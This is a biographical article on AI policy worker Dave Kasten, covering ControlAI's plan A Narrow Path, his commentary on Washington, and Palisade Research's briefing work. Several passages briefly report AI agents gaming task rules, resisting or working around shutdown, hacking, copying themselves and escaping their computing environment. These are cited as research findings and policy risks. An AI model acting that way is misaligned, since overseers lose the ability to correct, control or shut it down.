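# Dave Kasten: a career from consulting and national security work to AI policy

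## Education and early career in consulting and government contracting

Dave Kasten is head of policy at Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and warns that people could lose control of them. He first worked as a management consultant to public agencies and in corporate strategy at the video game company Activision Blizzard. He then moved into AI policy with ControlAI, a UK-based nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, and co-wrote its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) before joining Palisade.

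Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, though people use the word for different levels of ability. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, spoke of AI "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks". In the introduction to *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's staff wrote that companies are investing in systems they believe will surpass the collective capabilities of all humans. That is a much higher standard, because a system could outperform any single scientist and still fall short of all humans combined.

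Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down powerful AI systems. It doesn't require malice. Shutdown stops an AI agent from finishing its task, so an agent that pursues the task hard enough might work around the off switch. Palisade describes the outcome it wants to prevent as "permanent disempowerment", while *A Narrow Path* goes further and warns of human extinction, arguing that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. The danger depends largely on whether methods of control can catch up in time. Someone who expects them to, or who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, can accept these definitions without being alarmed.

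Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then take over more of the research. Progress speeds up if each generation speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down. Developers would then have less time to test each system before its successor arrived.

Before working on AI policy, Kasten was a consultant at both Booz Allen and McKinsey for government bodies concerned with defence, regulation and national security, according to the short biography on Palisade's staff page. This biography is the main source for the period, and it is an employer's profile rather than an independent account. It covers the two firms in a single phrase, so it is unclear which agencies he served at which firm, or which firm he joined first. Neither the biography nor the published summaries of a 2026 interview about his career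 include his education, the dates of these jobs, the names of his clients or any particular cybersecurity project.

Both firms sell services to government, but Booz Allen Hamilton is above all a government contractor. Federal agencies pay it for technical and analytical work, which its employees often do alongside civil servants and military staff. Its chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, told a group of US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the company was the leading provider of AI services to the federal government and had spent decades bringing new technologies into "national priority missions". That is the company's own description, but the career of one of its executives gives some idea of the range of its work. *Steven Escaravage*, a profile by the think tank CNAS, lists his work for the Department of Defense, including its Joint Artificial Intelligence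 Center, and for the Department of Veterans Affairs. Escaravage also ran the firm's business with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and much of the food supply, as that business moved from systems integration (making separate computer systems work together) towards advice on strategy and data analysis. Kasten is not known to have worked on any of these projects.

McKinsey is a general management consultancy best known for advising large companies. It also advises US federal agencies on matters such as organisation, spending and running large programmes. Consultants and contractors who do defence or intelligence work belong to what people in Washington call the national security community, along with the officials, military staff and analysts they work for.

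Palisade's biography lists Kasten's work in corporate strategy at Activision Blizzard but does not give his title or describe what he worked on. The corporate strategy team sets the company's overall strategy, leads its long-range planning and handles mergers and acquisitions, according to an Activision Blizzard job advertisement, *Sr Analyst, Corporate Strategy and Business Development*.

Kasten discussed his career on 12 August 2026 in a 23-minute interview with Guru Sethupathy for AI Governance Watch, a podcast about AI risk and corporate oversight. *Balancing rapid capabilities and national security*, from the podcast's host company, Optro, summarises his career path as "from government contracting to nonprofit work". The summary does not cover what he thought he had learned from the earlier jobs.

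Kasten has described the limits of his expertise in *davekasten's Shortform*, his running thread of brief posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In a comment there on non-disclosure agreements, he noted that he was not a lawyer but had "worked with a lot of them". In another post, he asked for things to study during a few weeks off, saying that he was fairly familiar with the broad policy and technical field but that the largest piece of code he had ever shipped was a few hundred lines of Python. He did not connect either remark to a particular employer.

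## The move into AI policy and the work at ControlAI

Kasten had probably moved into AI policy by the first half of 2024. The best evidence is his later essay *Welcome to the Essay Meta*, in which he recalled that he and his co-authors had written many drafts of *A Narrow Path* before a rival essay came out that June. He wrote "we" throughout, which could mean the group as a whole, so he may have joined partway through the drafting.

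He wrote on LessWrong that he was about to "think a bunch about AI policy" and asked whether anyone kept an up-to-date collection of existing AI safety proposals. He wanted something to show a person who "needs to see a spreadsheet" of all the ideas before accepting that one of them is best. The date of the post is uncertain, so it is unclear whether he asked before he started drafting or while he was drafting. It is also unclear what first persuaded him that AI was dangerous.

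Kasten's title at ControlAI and the dates he started and left are unknown. According to his biography on Palisade Research's site, he "worked with a UK-based AI policy nonprofit" on its policy recommendations and proposals. The biography doesn't name the nonprofit, but ControlAI fits the description and published the plan he co-wrote. "Worked with" could mean a staff job or a consulting contract.

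ControlAI already had a policy programme before *A Narrow Path*. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued that voluntary commitments by AI companies were an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. They wanted governments to set up a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI, cap the computing power used to train any model, and require developers to show that a system was safe before running dangerous experiments. *A Narrow Path* (2024) includes versions of all three ideas. Kasten did not co-write the earlier paper, so he more likely helped to develop and explain this programme than to originate it.

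### What *A Narrow Path* proposes

ControlAI published the plan in October 2024 on a website built for it. Citations usually list Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport as authors. Kasten counted it among his bigger achievements of that year, but there is no public breakdown of who wrote which part.

In their announcement, Miotti and colleagues assumed that AI does threaten extinction and asked what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together instead of one imposing its will. They said they had found no other plan that tried to answer this comprehensively. The plan's three phases cover what to do once a government accepts the assumption, so they contain little to persuade a reader who doubts it.

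Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, goes through its main provisions. Besides superintelligence itself, governments would prohibit:

- AI systems that improve other AI systems, which would block recursive self-improvement;
- systems that can escape the computing environment their operators put them in, since an operator can't switch off a copy running on somebody else's machine;
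- systems whose behaviour developers can't predict or keep within set bounds.

Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Developers would also need a licence for models above a certain size, which the plan measures largely by the computing power used in training. Computing power is a crude proxy for ability, but a regulator can measure it before training, when nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be.

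National regulators independent of politicians would enforce all this. They could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, have a team fired or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have to check who their customers are and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. One reader of the announcement worried that a provider would hesitate to use a kill switch when doing so would cost it money. The reader suggested that the regulator hold the switch instead and that companies be able to sue if it shut them down needlessly. The same reader then noticed that the proposal seemed to include something similar for later, using controls built into the chips.

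Miotti and colleagues wrote that Phase 0, "with correct execution", should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. That period is a target, not the length of a general ban on AI, and developers could continue training large models under licence in the meantime. Stopping everyone would be hard to achieve through national laws, because British or American law doesn't bind a laboratory in Shenzhen.

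Phase 1, Stability, is meant to address that. Countries would build international institutions strong enough to survive geopolitical rivalry and to stop rogue development by states or private groups. They would also run a joint AI research project called GUARD. A LessWrong reader compared the idea to a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors, which is roughly the consortium in the 2023 paper.

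In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. Miotti and colleagues gave priority to a science of measuring intelligence and to engineering methods that make a system safe by design. With such measurements, regulators could write rules based on what a system can do instead of how much computing went into it. Miotti and colleagues wanted to delay powerful AI only until people could control it, and they expected it to then bring large benefits, including an end to extreme poverty and almost unlimited energy.

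### Why they wrote an 80-page essay

Kasten explained the format in *Welcome to the Essay Meta*, which he wrote between the US election in November 2024 and the inauguration the following January. He gave three reasons for writing about 80 pages. First, nobody had published a comprehensive report that took a relatively strict approach to AI risk. Second, the existing ideas were scattered across "random Google Docs and think tank reports and LessWrong forum posts", a problem he had already run into when he asked LessWrong for a list. Third, the proposal would be "on the shelf" for governments to use when they needed it.

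*Situational Awareness*, a rival essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was published before their work. Aschenbrenner predicted that recursive self-improvement would soon drive an arms race to superintelligence, with the United States fighting to keep control. Kasten thought it very plausibly the most influential essay of 2024. He generally agreed with its description of the problem but disagreed with many of its solutions.

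In video games, a "meta" is the set of strategies that work best given the current rules and how everyone else is playing. Kasten claimed that the long, opinionated essay had become one of those strategies in policy debate. He argued that this had happened before, in the early Cold War, when the diplomat George Kennan's article on Soviet conduct helped shape American opinion. He saw similar conditions in 2024, with great uncertainty about the world and a public that no longer trusted the usual experts in government, business and the media. Writers could also now earn a living directly from readers through services such as Substack.

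The traditional advice for people who want to influence Washington is to master the one- or two-page memo. Kasten still saw a use for it with some audiences but thought it had become too short to be compelling and too long to tweet. He expected organisations that publish only an agreed institutional view to lose prestige to individual experts who are open about their biases. He also had in mind readers in the AI industry, many of whom read very long posts for pleasure, and even the AI models they train on such writing.

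Later events gave him some support. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a long scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, on its own website. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Still, Kasten reasoned mostly from essays that had succeeded, and officials have presumably ignored many other long essays on well-designed websites. The message may also matter more than the form. Aschenbrenner told Americans that they had to win a race, and Kasten saw traces of that essay in the statements of the incoming Trump administration. *A Narrow Path* asked governments to stop the race, and Kasten did not report that it had a similar influence.

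The plan is also in some tension with his view of what an essay is. He traced the form back to Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French writer who used essays to try out ideas he only half believed, and concluded that an essay is "a guess at what might be true". *A Narrow Path* reads much less like a guess, because it lists conditions that governments must satisfy and prescribes penalties for breaking them. The announcement did say, however, that nobody had a full solution and that the plan was expected to be revised.

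### Objections and replies

The proposed ban on AI systems improving other AI systems immediately drew objections on LessWrong. One reader argued that it would guard against few dangers the other rules didn't already cover, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. A co-author answered that the ban covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. This exempted most innocuous software and so made the policy less burdensome. Another reader then pointed out that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system, because developers obtain it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it performs well.

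That is a good reply. The definition excludes ordinary programs, and it needn't take ChatGPT off the market, since the rule concerns AI that improves AI. But a company that used a chatbot to help build its next model could well be breaking the law. Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous one thinks automated AI research is. Someone who sees it as the main route to losing control of AI will want the rule to cover this case.

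A separate worry is the plan's reliance on computing power. One early reader called this its primary weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and monitoring large data centres does little to stop better algorithms. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* also describes ways around a licensing threshold. A laboratory could train several models that each fall just below the limit and merge them afterwards, buy chips on the grey market, or give a modest model much more computing power when it answers questions, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

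Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, accepted much of the premise. He wrote that within a few years superintelligence might require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible, and concluded that governments must act before then. He argued that the industry is easy to monitor for now. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs by the American company Nvidia, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The largest data centres draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

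This answer is fair for 2026 but poor for a plan that has to hold for 20 years, because regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold if algorithms improve as Miotti expects. They would end up inspecting far smaller computers than at the start. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but an inspector has to get inside, or read records from the chips, to find out what it is training.

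The plan would be harder to carry out in China. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines how it would fare under Chinese institutions and finds weaknesses at several levels. Phase 0 depends on independent regulators, but Chinese regulators answer to political leaders and face pressure from business. Local officials, whose careers depend on growth, might shield a successful AI company in their region. The paper cites the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors until Beijing sent in its own inspectors.

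The critic argued that China has reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but would have less to lose by leaving the treaty once it can make its own. The United States may also see little point in holding back its own companies while a competitor catches up, and the critic suggested that Washington and the leading laboratories could currently be the bigger obstacle. The plan addresses states that don't cooperate only in Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. The critic wanted incentives from the start, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the profits from safe AI. For China, the treaty could rely on verification and technical competence instead of independent regulators, as international inspections of its civil nuclear plants already do.

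ControlAI does not seem to have answered this critique directly, but Miotti's essay contains a partial reply. He admitted that competition with China is tense and that Washington has little interest in cooperating, but argued that no country gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces. He said countries inside the agreement could use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to develop the technology. He added that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, yet no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945.

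The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world has avoided nuclear war partly because governments with nuclear weapons choose not to use them. ControlAI argues that nobody could make that choice with superintelligence, because the danger begins once someone builds it. If so, a superintelligence treaty with the same record as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed. Miotti's point about shared interest is more promising, but it can persuade only governments that already believe superintelligence would escape their control. A government that expects to keep control has a strong reason to build it first.

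A legal paper, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), warns more generally that prohibition alone rarely stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. The size of the industry helps ControlAI's case, because a data centre with the power demand of a city is much harder to hide than a small laboratory, and moving one offshore still means buying chips from the same few suppliers. The objection will get stronger if the hardware requirements fall.

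Some readers complained about the evidence in *A Narrow Path*, not the policy. One checked its opening claims against their footnotes and judged about half of them accurate as stated. *A Narrow Path* supported its claim that people can build AI to rival humanity with a March 2023 magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. It gave no source for its estimate that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader thought the first claim was probably true anyway. The sourcing was careless for a document meant to persuade officials, but the plan's proposals don't depend on those footnotes.

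### The idea of a legal ban in late 2026

When ControlAI published its plan, a ban on superintelligence had few prominent supporters. A year later, some 68,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* They wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The statement sets no date for this, unlike *A Narrow Path*, which has a 20-year target. Miotti named Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among those who called for a prohibition that autumn. He also counted more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who had warned of the danger and asked for binding limits, up to a ban.

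US government policy has not gone nearly as far. Miotti described two measures, an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release and export controls used to keep foreign nationals from using some of Anthropic's models. Neither measure stops a company from training a more powerful system.

Other people who worry about superintelligence would rather slow its development than ban it. In July 2026 six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, published a plan to spread that development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems involved.

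In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, the magazine Reason ran an article on the bill headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. This objection resembles the complaint about found systems two years earlier, that a definition broad enough to cover superintelligence before it exists may also cover products people already use.

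The bill has not become law. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, which Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. According to Reason, Casar has named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. A LessWrong reader had advised ControlAI to drop that part of Phase 0.

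## Explaining Washington to the AI safety community

In 2024 and 2025 Kasten often wrote on LessWrong about how Washington works. Before one conference for the site's readers, he asked what they wished somebody would write to connect DC policy with their concerns. Most of his posts were a few sentences long, and he labelled several as guesses. The posts give an insider's view of official Washington, but he rarely offered evidence beyond his own experience.

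### Getting officials to listen

In late October 2024 Kasten recounted a conversation he'd had at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers and LessWrong readers, with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and some employees of leading AI companies. Someone had asked whether Washington listens to whistleblowers. Kasten answered that it has a script for them, and that resigning in protest has been a key part of it, especially since the Nixon years. In the best-known case, in October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

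Kasten's own example came from a New Yorker article published that month about the intelligence experts who assess foreign interference in US elections. Their chair told the magazine that if senior leaders ever overruled the experts, the chair would be responsible for speaking out. The position therefore goes to a civil servant who is already eligible to retire and so can afford to quit.

This shows that officials plan for protest resignations, but not how often anyone acts on one. An engineer leaving an AI company is in a weaker position than a senior civil servant, because officials don't know the engineer and a non-disclosure agreement may apply. Kasten had addressed non-disclosure agreements earlier, probably in May 2024. As he understood the law, such an agreement can't stop someone from answering a subpoena, though the former employer can ask a court to protect the testimony. He wanted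 Congress or law enforcement to subpoena people who had resigned from OpenAI. A reader reasonably asked what the subpoena would be for, since it would need to be part of an investigation into something specific.

He also told readers that they could get a meeting just by emailing a congressional office. One reader, who hated going to Washington, asked whether the trip was necessary. Kasten replied that staff also meet people in their home districts or by video call. He mentioned that Senator Adam Schiff had not yet settled on his local offices, which dates the exchange to around the start of 2025.

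In March 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. Kasten urged LessWrong readers to respond before the deadline that Saturday. He assured them that officials would read the comments, and claimed that many comments on one issue usually influence any White House. He was drafting a submission for his employer but said he was posting in a personal capacity. The White House later counted more than 10,000 submissions, and it is hard to tell how much they changed the plan it published in July.

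One reader doubted whether people worried about AI should want the government to understand how powerful it might become. Officials might slow it down, but they might also try to build it first. Even if they could control it, a government with sole possession of such a system could set up a permanent dictatorship. Kasten apparently replied that governments were already doing most of what an enthusiast for faster AI would want, so informing them added relatively little risk. This addresses the worry about speeding up AI but not the one about dictatorship.

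Kasten had some reason to think that powerful people would be receptive. In an undated post, he described a think tank event he had attended in Washington the night before. The average attendee worried about near-term harms and AI ethics, while the most senior people seemed much more concerned about catastrophe. Readers suggested that junior staff lack the standing to raise enormous problems, or that rich and powerful people feel safe from everyday ones. Kasten found both ideas plausible. He also suspected that some attendees talked about near-term harms because they thought it was the higher-status concern, even though the highest-status people disagreed. He was describing a single evening, and said he had nowhere near enough evidence to choose an explanation.

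He discussed the government's view of AI at greater length in episode 233 of *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, a podcast popular with LessWrong readers. The hosts called his account "rather inspiring and hopeful" but did not explain why in their announcement. The episode's date, his main claims and his reasons for hope are unconfirmed. His posts suggest some possible reasons, such as how easy it is to meet congressional staff and the concern he saw among senior people.

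### China and 2027

Kasten thought people outside Washington underestimated how much suspicion of China they would meet there. In a post probably written in 2024, he described a baseline assumption there that China is a "faithless negotiating partner" and will by default want to start a war with America in 2027 or later. He stressed that he was reporting this view without endorsing it, and he didn't see why anyone should take another country's statements about the year of a future war at face value.

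A reader objected that China doesn't want a war with a nuclear-armed America, and that it wants to control the territory it claims, including Taiwan, without American interference. Kasten agreed that many people would put it that way, but he stood by his wording. Another reader asked whether China had ever announced a war for 2027. Others in the thread traced the year to China's target for modernising its military, and to a belief in Washington that Xi Jinping had ordered his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. An order to be ready is not a decision to attack, so the first reader's wording describes China's aims better, though Kasten's may still describe how people in Washington talk.

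Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024) draws on interviews with people in Congress, the Pentagon and think tanks. The year mattered to them, but they were split over whether the United States was in a sprint or a marathon with China, and whether it could prepare for both. The assumption Kasten described was therefore common, but it didn't settle what the United States should do.

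An AI treaty of the kind proposed in *A Narrow Path* is harder to sell to officials who expect China to cheat. They will want to know how inspectors would catch cheating before they hear about the benefits of cooperation. Racing also has difficulties. Kasten pointed out that merging private AI companies into a national effort like the Manhattan Project could lose six months to a year to reorganisation. A government in a close race might avoid a merger for that reason.

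### Military force

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and could then escalate to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, strikes on data centres. In the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, one reader praised its candour about strikes.

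Kasten replied that the gap between AI policy and national security on this subject confused him. National security officials had said explicitly that they might answer some cyberattacks with "kinetic" force, which means blowing things up. People in AI policy seemed to rule out such responses without consciously deciding to. He added that any day American servicemembers go into combat is a bad day, and that nobody should choose these options lightly.

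He was right about the officials. In its 2011 strategy for cyberspace, the Obama administration reserved the right to respond to hostile acts online with military means. But officials have not agreed on when to do so. According to *Defining the red line for cyberwar* (2026), former directors of the National Security Agency were still divided in March 2026. Paul Nakasone wanted to leave the president broad discretion, while Mike Rogers preferred thresholds set in advance, such as loss of life or damage to critical infrastructure.

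Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought many people in AI policy would, if pressed, accept military force in some scenarios, but avoided the subject for fear of a gaffe. Kasten said he was probably too immersed in the DC policy world to understand this. In that world, the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then insist that the military could never act against it.

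The fear began in 2023, when Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments enforcing a moratorium on AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and opponents mocked him for it. A reader told Kasten that his comparison with cyberattacks didn't fit this case, because Yudkowsky was proposing to strike before any attack had happened. That difference matters because a country that has been attacked has a much stronger legal and political case for using force than one that fears what a rival's computers might do later. Kasten's comparison shows that officials can discuss bombing in response to something done with computers, but it doesn't show that they would accept a first strike.

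The same reader thought Yudkowsky could have persuaded more officials by describing the steps that would come before a strike, such as an international agreement and chip tracking. But those steps may not hold for long. Another reader argued that cyberattacks can't reliably disable a data centre for more than days or weeks. If so, a government that relied on sabotage would soon have to choose between bombing and giving up.

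### Secrets and spies

Kasten guessed that the national security and AI safety communities talk so differently about danger because national security people had, on average, come to terms many years earlier with the possibility that everyone might die. Some, he thought, had done so in the 1980s while thinking about Soviet nuclear attack. He held this hypothesis "super weakly".

Kasten disliked some of the AI safety community's vocabulary. "Warning shot" usually means an AI incident serious enough to alert the world before a worse one. He thought "mass casualty event" was more honest if advocates expected many people to die. A reader pointed out that an AI system could nearly escape its developers' control without killing anyone, and Kasten agreed. When another reader argued that mass unemployment would move voters more than any such incident, Kasten admitted he found this more persuasive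 than he used to.

He had a more basic objection to "infohazard", a term for information that does harm when it spreads. He called the concept a dead end because somebody has to handle dangerous information in order to reduce the danger. Government analysts watch the Islamic State's beheading videos to help stop the killers, and some of them suffer for it. One reader disagreed, saying the concept leads to sharing the information only with a very short list of trusted people. The response, which also appears to be Kasten's, was that he couldn't be sure of spotting a foreign spy among his friends, since even US intelligence agencies can't. A short list reduces the number of people who could leak, but it needs other safeguards too.

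He also thought official secrets could be useful in testing AI. Government evaluators can compare models from several companies and draw on classified intelligence about how hostile states use them. They can also check whether a model can provide information that private testers aren't allowed to have, such as how to design part of a nuclear weapon.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling policy

Kasten applied the same concern about spies to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company's responsible scaling policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic revised the policy on 15 October 2024, and Kasten reviewed the new version on LessWrong soon afterwards. He found it much more "professionally paranoid" than the original but thought it still needed stronger defences against human spies, as opposed to hackers.

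He was also encouraged by signs that staff were using the policy. Anthropic had finished a round of evaluations three days late and reported this as a lapse, according to its public history of the document (Anthropic, 2026). Kasten took this as a small sign that some employees were guarding against "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gets so used to minor breaches that serious ones start to look normal. He said he wasn't sure that such policies were sufficient.

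The late tests were probably the least serious of the four lapses Anthropic disclosed. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, so they could have understated it. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin its policy required. It dealt with the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

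*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described the company's new approach as "more flexible and nuanced". Another LessWrong reader thought the revision had substantially weakened the policy, because the first version had at least tried to specify which test results would trigger which response. This is a bigger problem than the ones Kasten raised, because staff can scrupulously follow a policy that is too weak.

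In a later comment, Kasten encouraged Anthropic to show outsiders how the policy affected its daily work. He also wanted it to open a Washington office where ordinary staff worked alongside the lobbyists. An aide who needed an opinion on a bill by the next day could then call a friend from the climbing gym who worked there. He warned that many people in Washington outside defence and national security still thought AI was a scam or a fad. He acknowledged that some of his suggestions might serve his own interests, since he worked in AI policy.

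Anthropic moved partly in the opposite direction on spies. Its October 2024 security plans included limits on each employee's access, a programme against insider threats and office sweeps for listening devices. But in May 2025 it narrowed the standard its security had to meet. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

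Kasten nevertheless defended Anthropic in an argument later that year. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, had questioned whether it was secure against insiders at the cloud companies that run Claude for it. Kasten called this an assertion without an argument. Other readers then argued that because a server has to decrypt a model's numerical weights to run it, an Amazon executive with physical access to the machine could copy them. Kasten replied that cloud companies have secure hardware and guarded buildings, and also host top-secret government data. He offered to change sides if somebody showed why those protections would fail. A critic answered that, as far as he knew, Claude ran in ordinary data centres and not only in the top-secret ones.

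The critics had the better case, because Kasten was partly guessing at what protections Anthropic and Amazon might have arranged. But nobody in the exchange showed that the theft would work.

Anthropic has since changed the policy far more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious safety measures for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

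## Head of policy at Palisade Research

Kasten joined Palisade Research in 2025 to lead its full-time presence in Washington, according to *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal Palisade published that December. He probably started early in the year, though the month is unknown. In a July 2026 advertisement for a congressional specialist, Palisade wrote that its team had been engaging Congress for about a year and a half. Kasten was also drafting a submission to the White House for an employer in March 2025, though that employer may still have been ControlAI.

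Palisade had tried to influence federal policy before Kasten arrived. In October 2024, it commented on a Commerce Department proposal that would have required developers of advanced AI models to report to the government. It wanted stronger requirements for "dual-use" models, which have civilian uses but could also help militaries or criminals. But its staff visited Washington only occasionally. Kasten lives there, so he can meet the same officials repeatedly. He was still head of policy in August 2026.

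### The organisation and its staff

Palisade is a small charity based in Berkeley, California. In February 2026 its website listed 18 people, and Kasten was the only one with a policy title. Palisade's mission is to help people and institutions understand AI agents well enough to avoid permanently losing power to them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. According to *Policy Generalist*, a 2026 Palisade job advertisement, the charity's researchers have demonstrated agents gaming the rules of a task, resisting shutdown, hacking, and copying themselves, which gives the policy staff evidence to show officials.

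Jeffrey Ladish, the executive director, helped build Anthropic's information security programme before starting Palisade. Ladish says in *About*, a profile on his website, that he did this through his consulting company, Gordian, and that he has helped advise the White House and the Department of Defense. He and Kasten therefore both came to AI policy from security work, although Ladish's was more technical.

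Eli Tyre, the head of strategy, has worked on risks from advanced AI since 2015. He taught and wrote courses for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and did contract work for several AI safety organisations. He also helps with grantmaking at Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of Palisade's funders. John Steidley, the chief of staff, is a former programmer. Palisade listed these titles in February 2026, and they may have changed since.

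When Kasten's first year at Palisade ended, in December 2025, the organization had only enough money for about seven months, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match up to $1,133,000 in donations. Seven months later Palisade was hiring four people for the policy team, so it had presumably raised more money.

### Briefing officials

By the end of 2025, Palisade had briefed dozens of policymakers within a year, including members of Congress and executive branch officials. Much of this work is explaining other people's research. Palisade found that many of the main results on AI capabilities hadn't reached Washington, so it showed officials the trend lines published by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. Palisade also showed officials examples, collected by the research group Apollo,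 of the reasoning that models write out while working through a problem.

Its staff have experimented with ways to make such material persuasive. In test briefings, they gave participants a simple cipher and a minute or two to think about how to break it. Participants then watched DeepSeek's r1, a Chinese AI model, try one hypothesis after another in writing until it found the answer, usually much faster than they could. An earlier version used a graduate-level mathematics problem and impressed people less, because nobody in the room could follow the problem or the model's reasoning. After the cipher exercise, people stopped objecting that AI can't really think or be creative. A staff member suspected that many would still say AI can't be creative if asked, but no longer found this relevant.

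The exercise is a good answer to someone who thinks AI only repeats what it has read. It is much less useful for judging whether AI is dangerous, since a model can be excellent at ciphers and still follow instructions.

### From briefings to bills

In its December 2025 appeal, Palisade said it would work with policymakers on draft proposals so that they would be ready to respond "when the situation demands it". Kasten had given a similar reason for writing *A Narrow Path*, which he wanted governments to have ready for when they needed it. By the following summer, Palisade Research's *Regulatory and Legal Policy Expert* described AI policy as moving from awareness among policymakers to a need for action.

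This was one of four jobs listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* in early July 2026. The others were a congressional policy lead, a national security expert and a policy generalist. All four would report to Kasten, and their salaries would total between $500,000 and $660,000 a year.

The congressional lead would brief offices on Capitol Hill, get to know their staff and increase the number of offices that Palisade speaks to regularly. Palisade Research's *Congressional Policy Lead* also lists developing "floor-ready" proposals as part of the job. These are detailed enough for an office to take to legislative counsel, the lawyers in Congress who turn a member's idea into the text of a bill. A congressional office has a small staff covering every subject from farming to foreign policy, so it may welcome a detailed proposal on a technical subject. The proposal still needs a member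 willing to sponsor the bill and spend time on it.

The lead would also plan around bills that Congress has to pass, such as the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and has passed every year for more than six decades. Most bills never get a vote, so members try to attach their proposals to one that is almost certain to become law. They have to act early because the House and Senate armed services committees write their versions first, and a sponsor who misses that stage has to win a floor amendment or persuade the negotiators who merge the two versions.

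Federal agencies can make some rules without a new law. They publish proposed regulations in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and must usually consider public comments before finalizing them. The legal expert would write such comments, draft proposals for the executive branch, and work out how Supreme Court rulings affect what is feasible. Palisade names no ruling, but an obvious example is *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An AI regulator that relied on a vaguely worded law would now be more likely to lose in court, so Congress would have to spell out the regulator's powers.

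US tax law allows a charity of Palisade's kind to lobby, but not as a substantial part of what it does. Explaining AI to a congressional aide is generally not lobbying, but asking a member of Congress to support a particular bill is.

The generalist would look for new ways to reach people who influence officials, including journalists and think tanks. Palisade already advises Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, before media appearances, and it found test readers for drafts of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President Vance later read.

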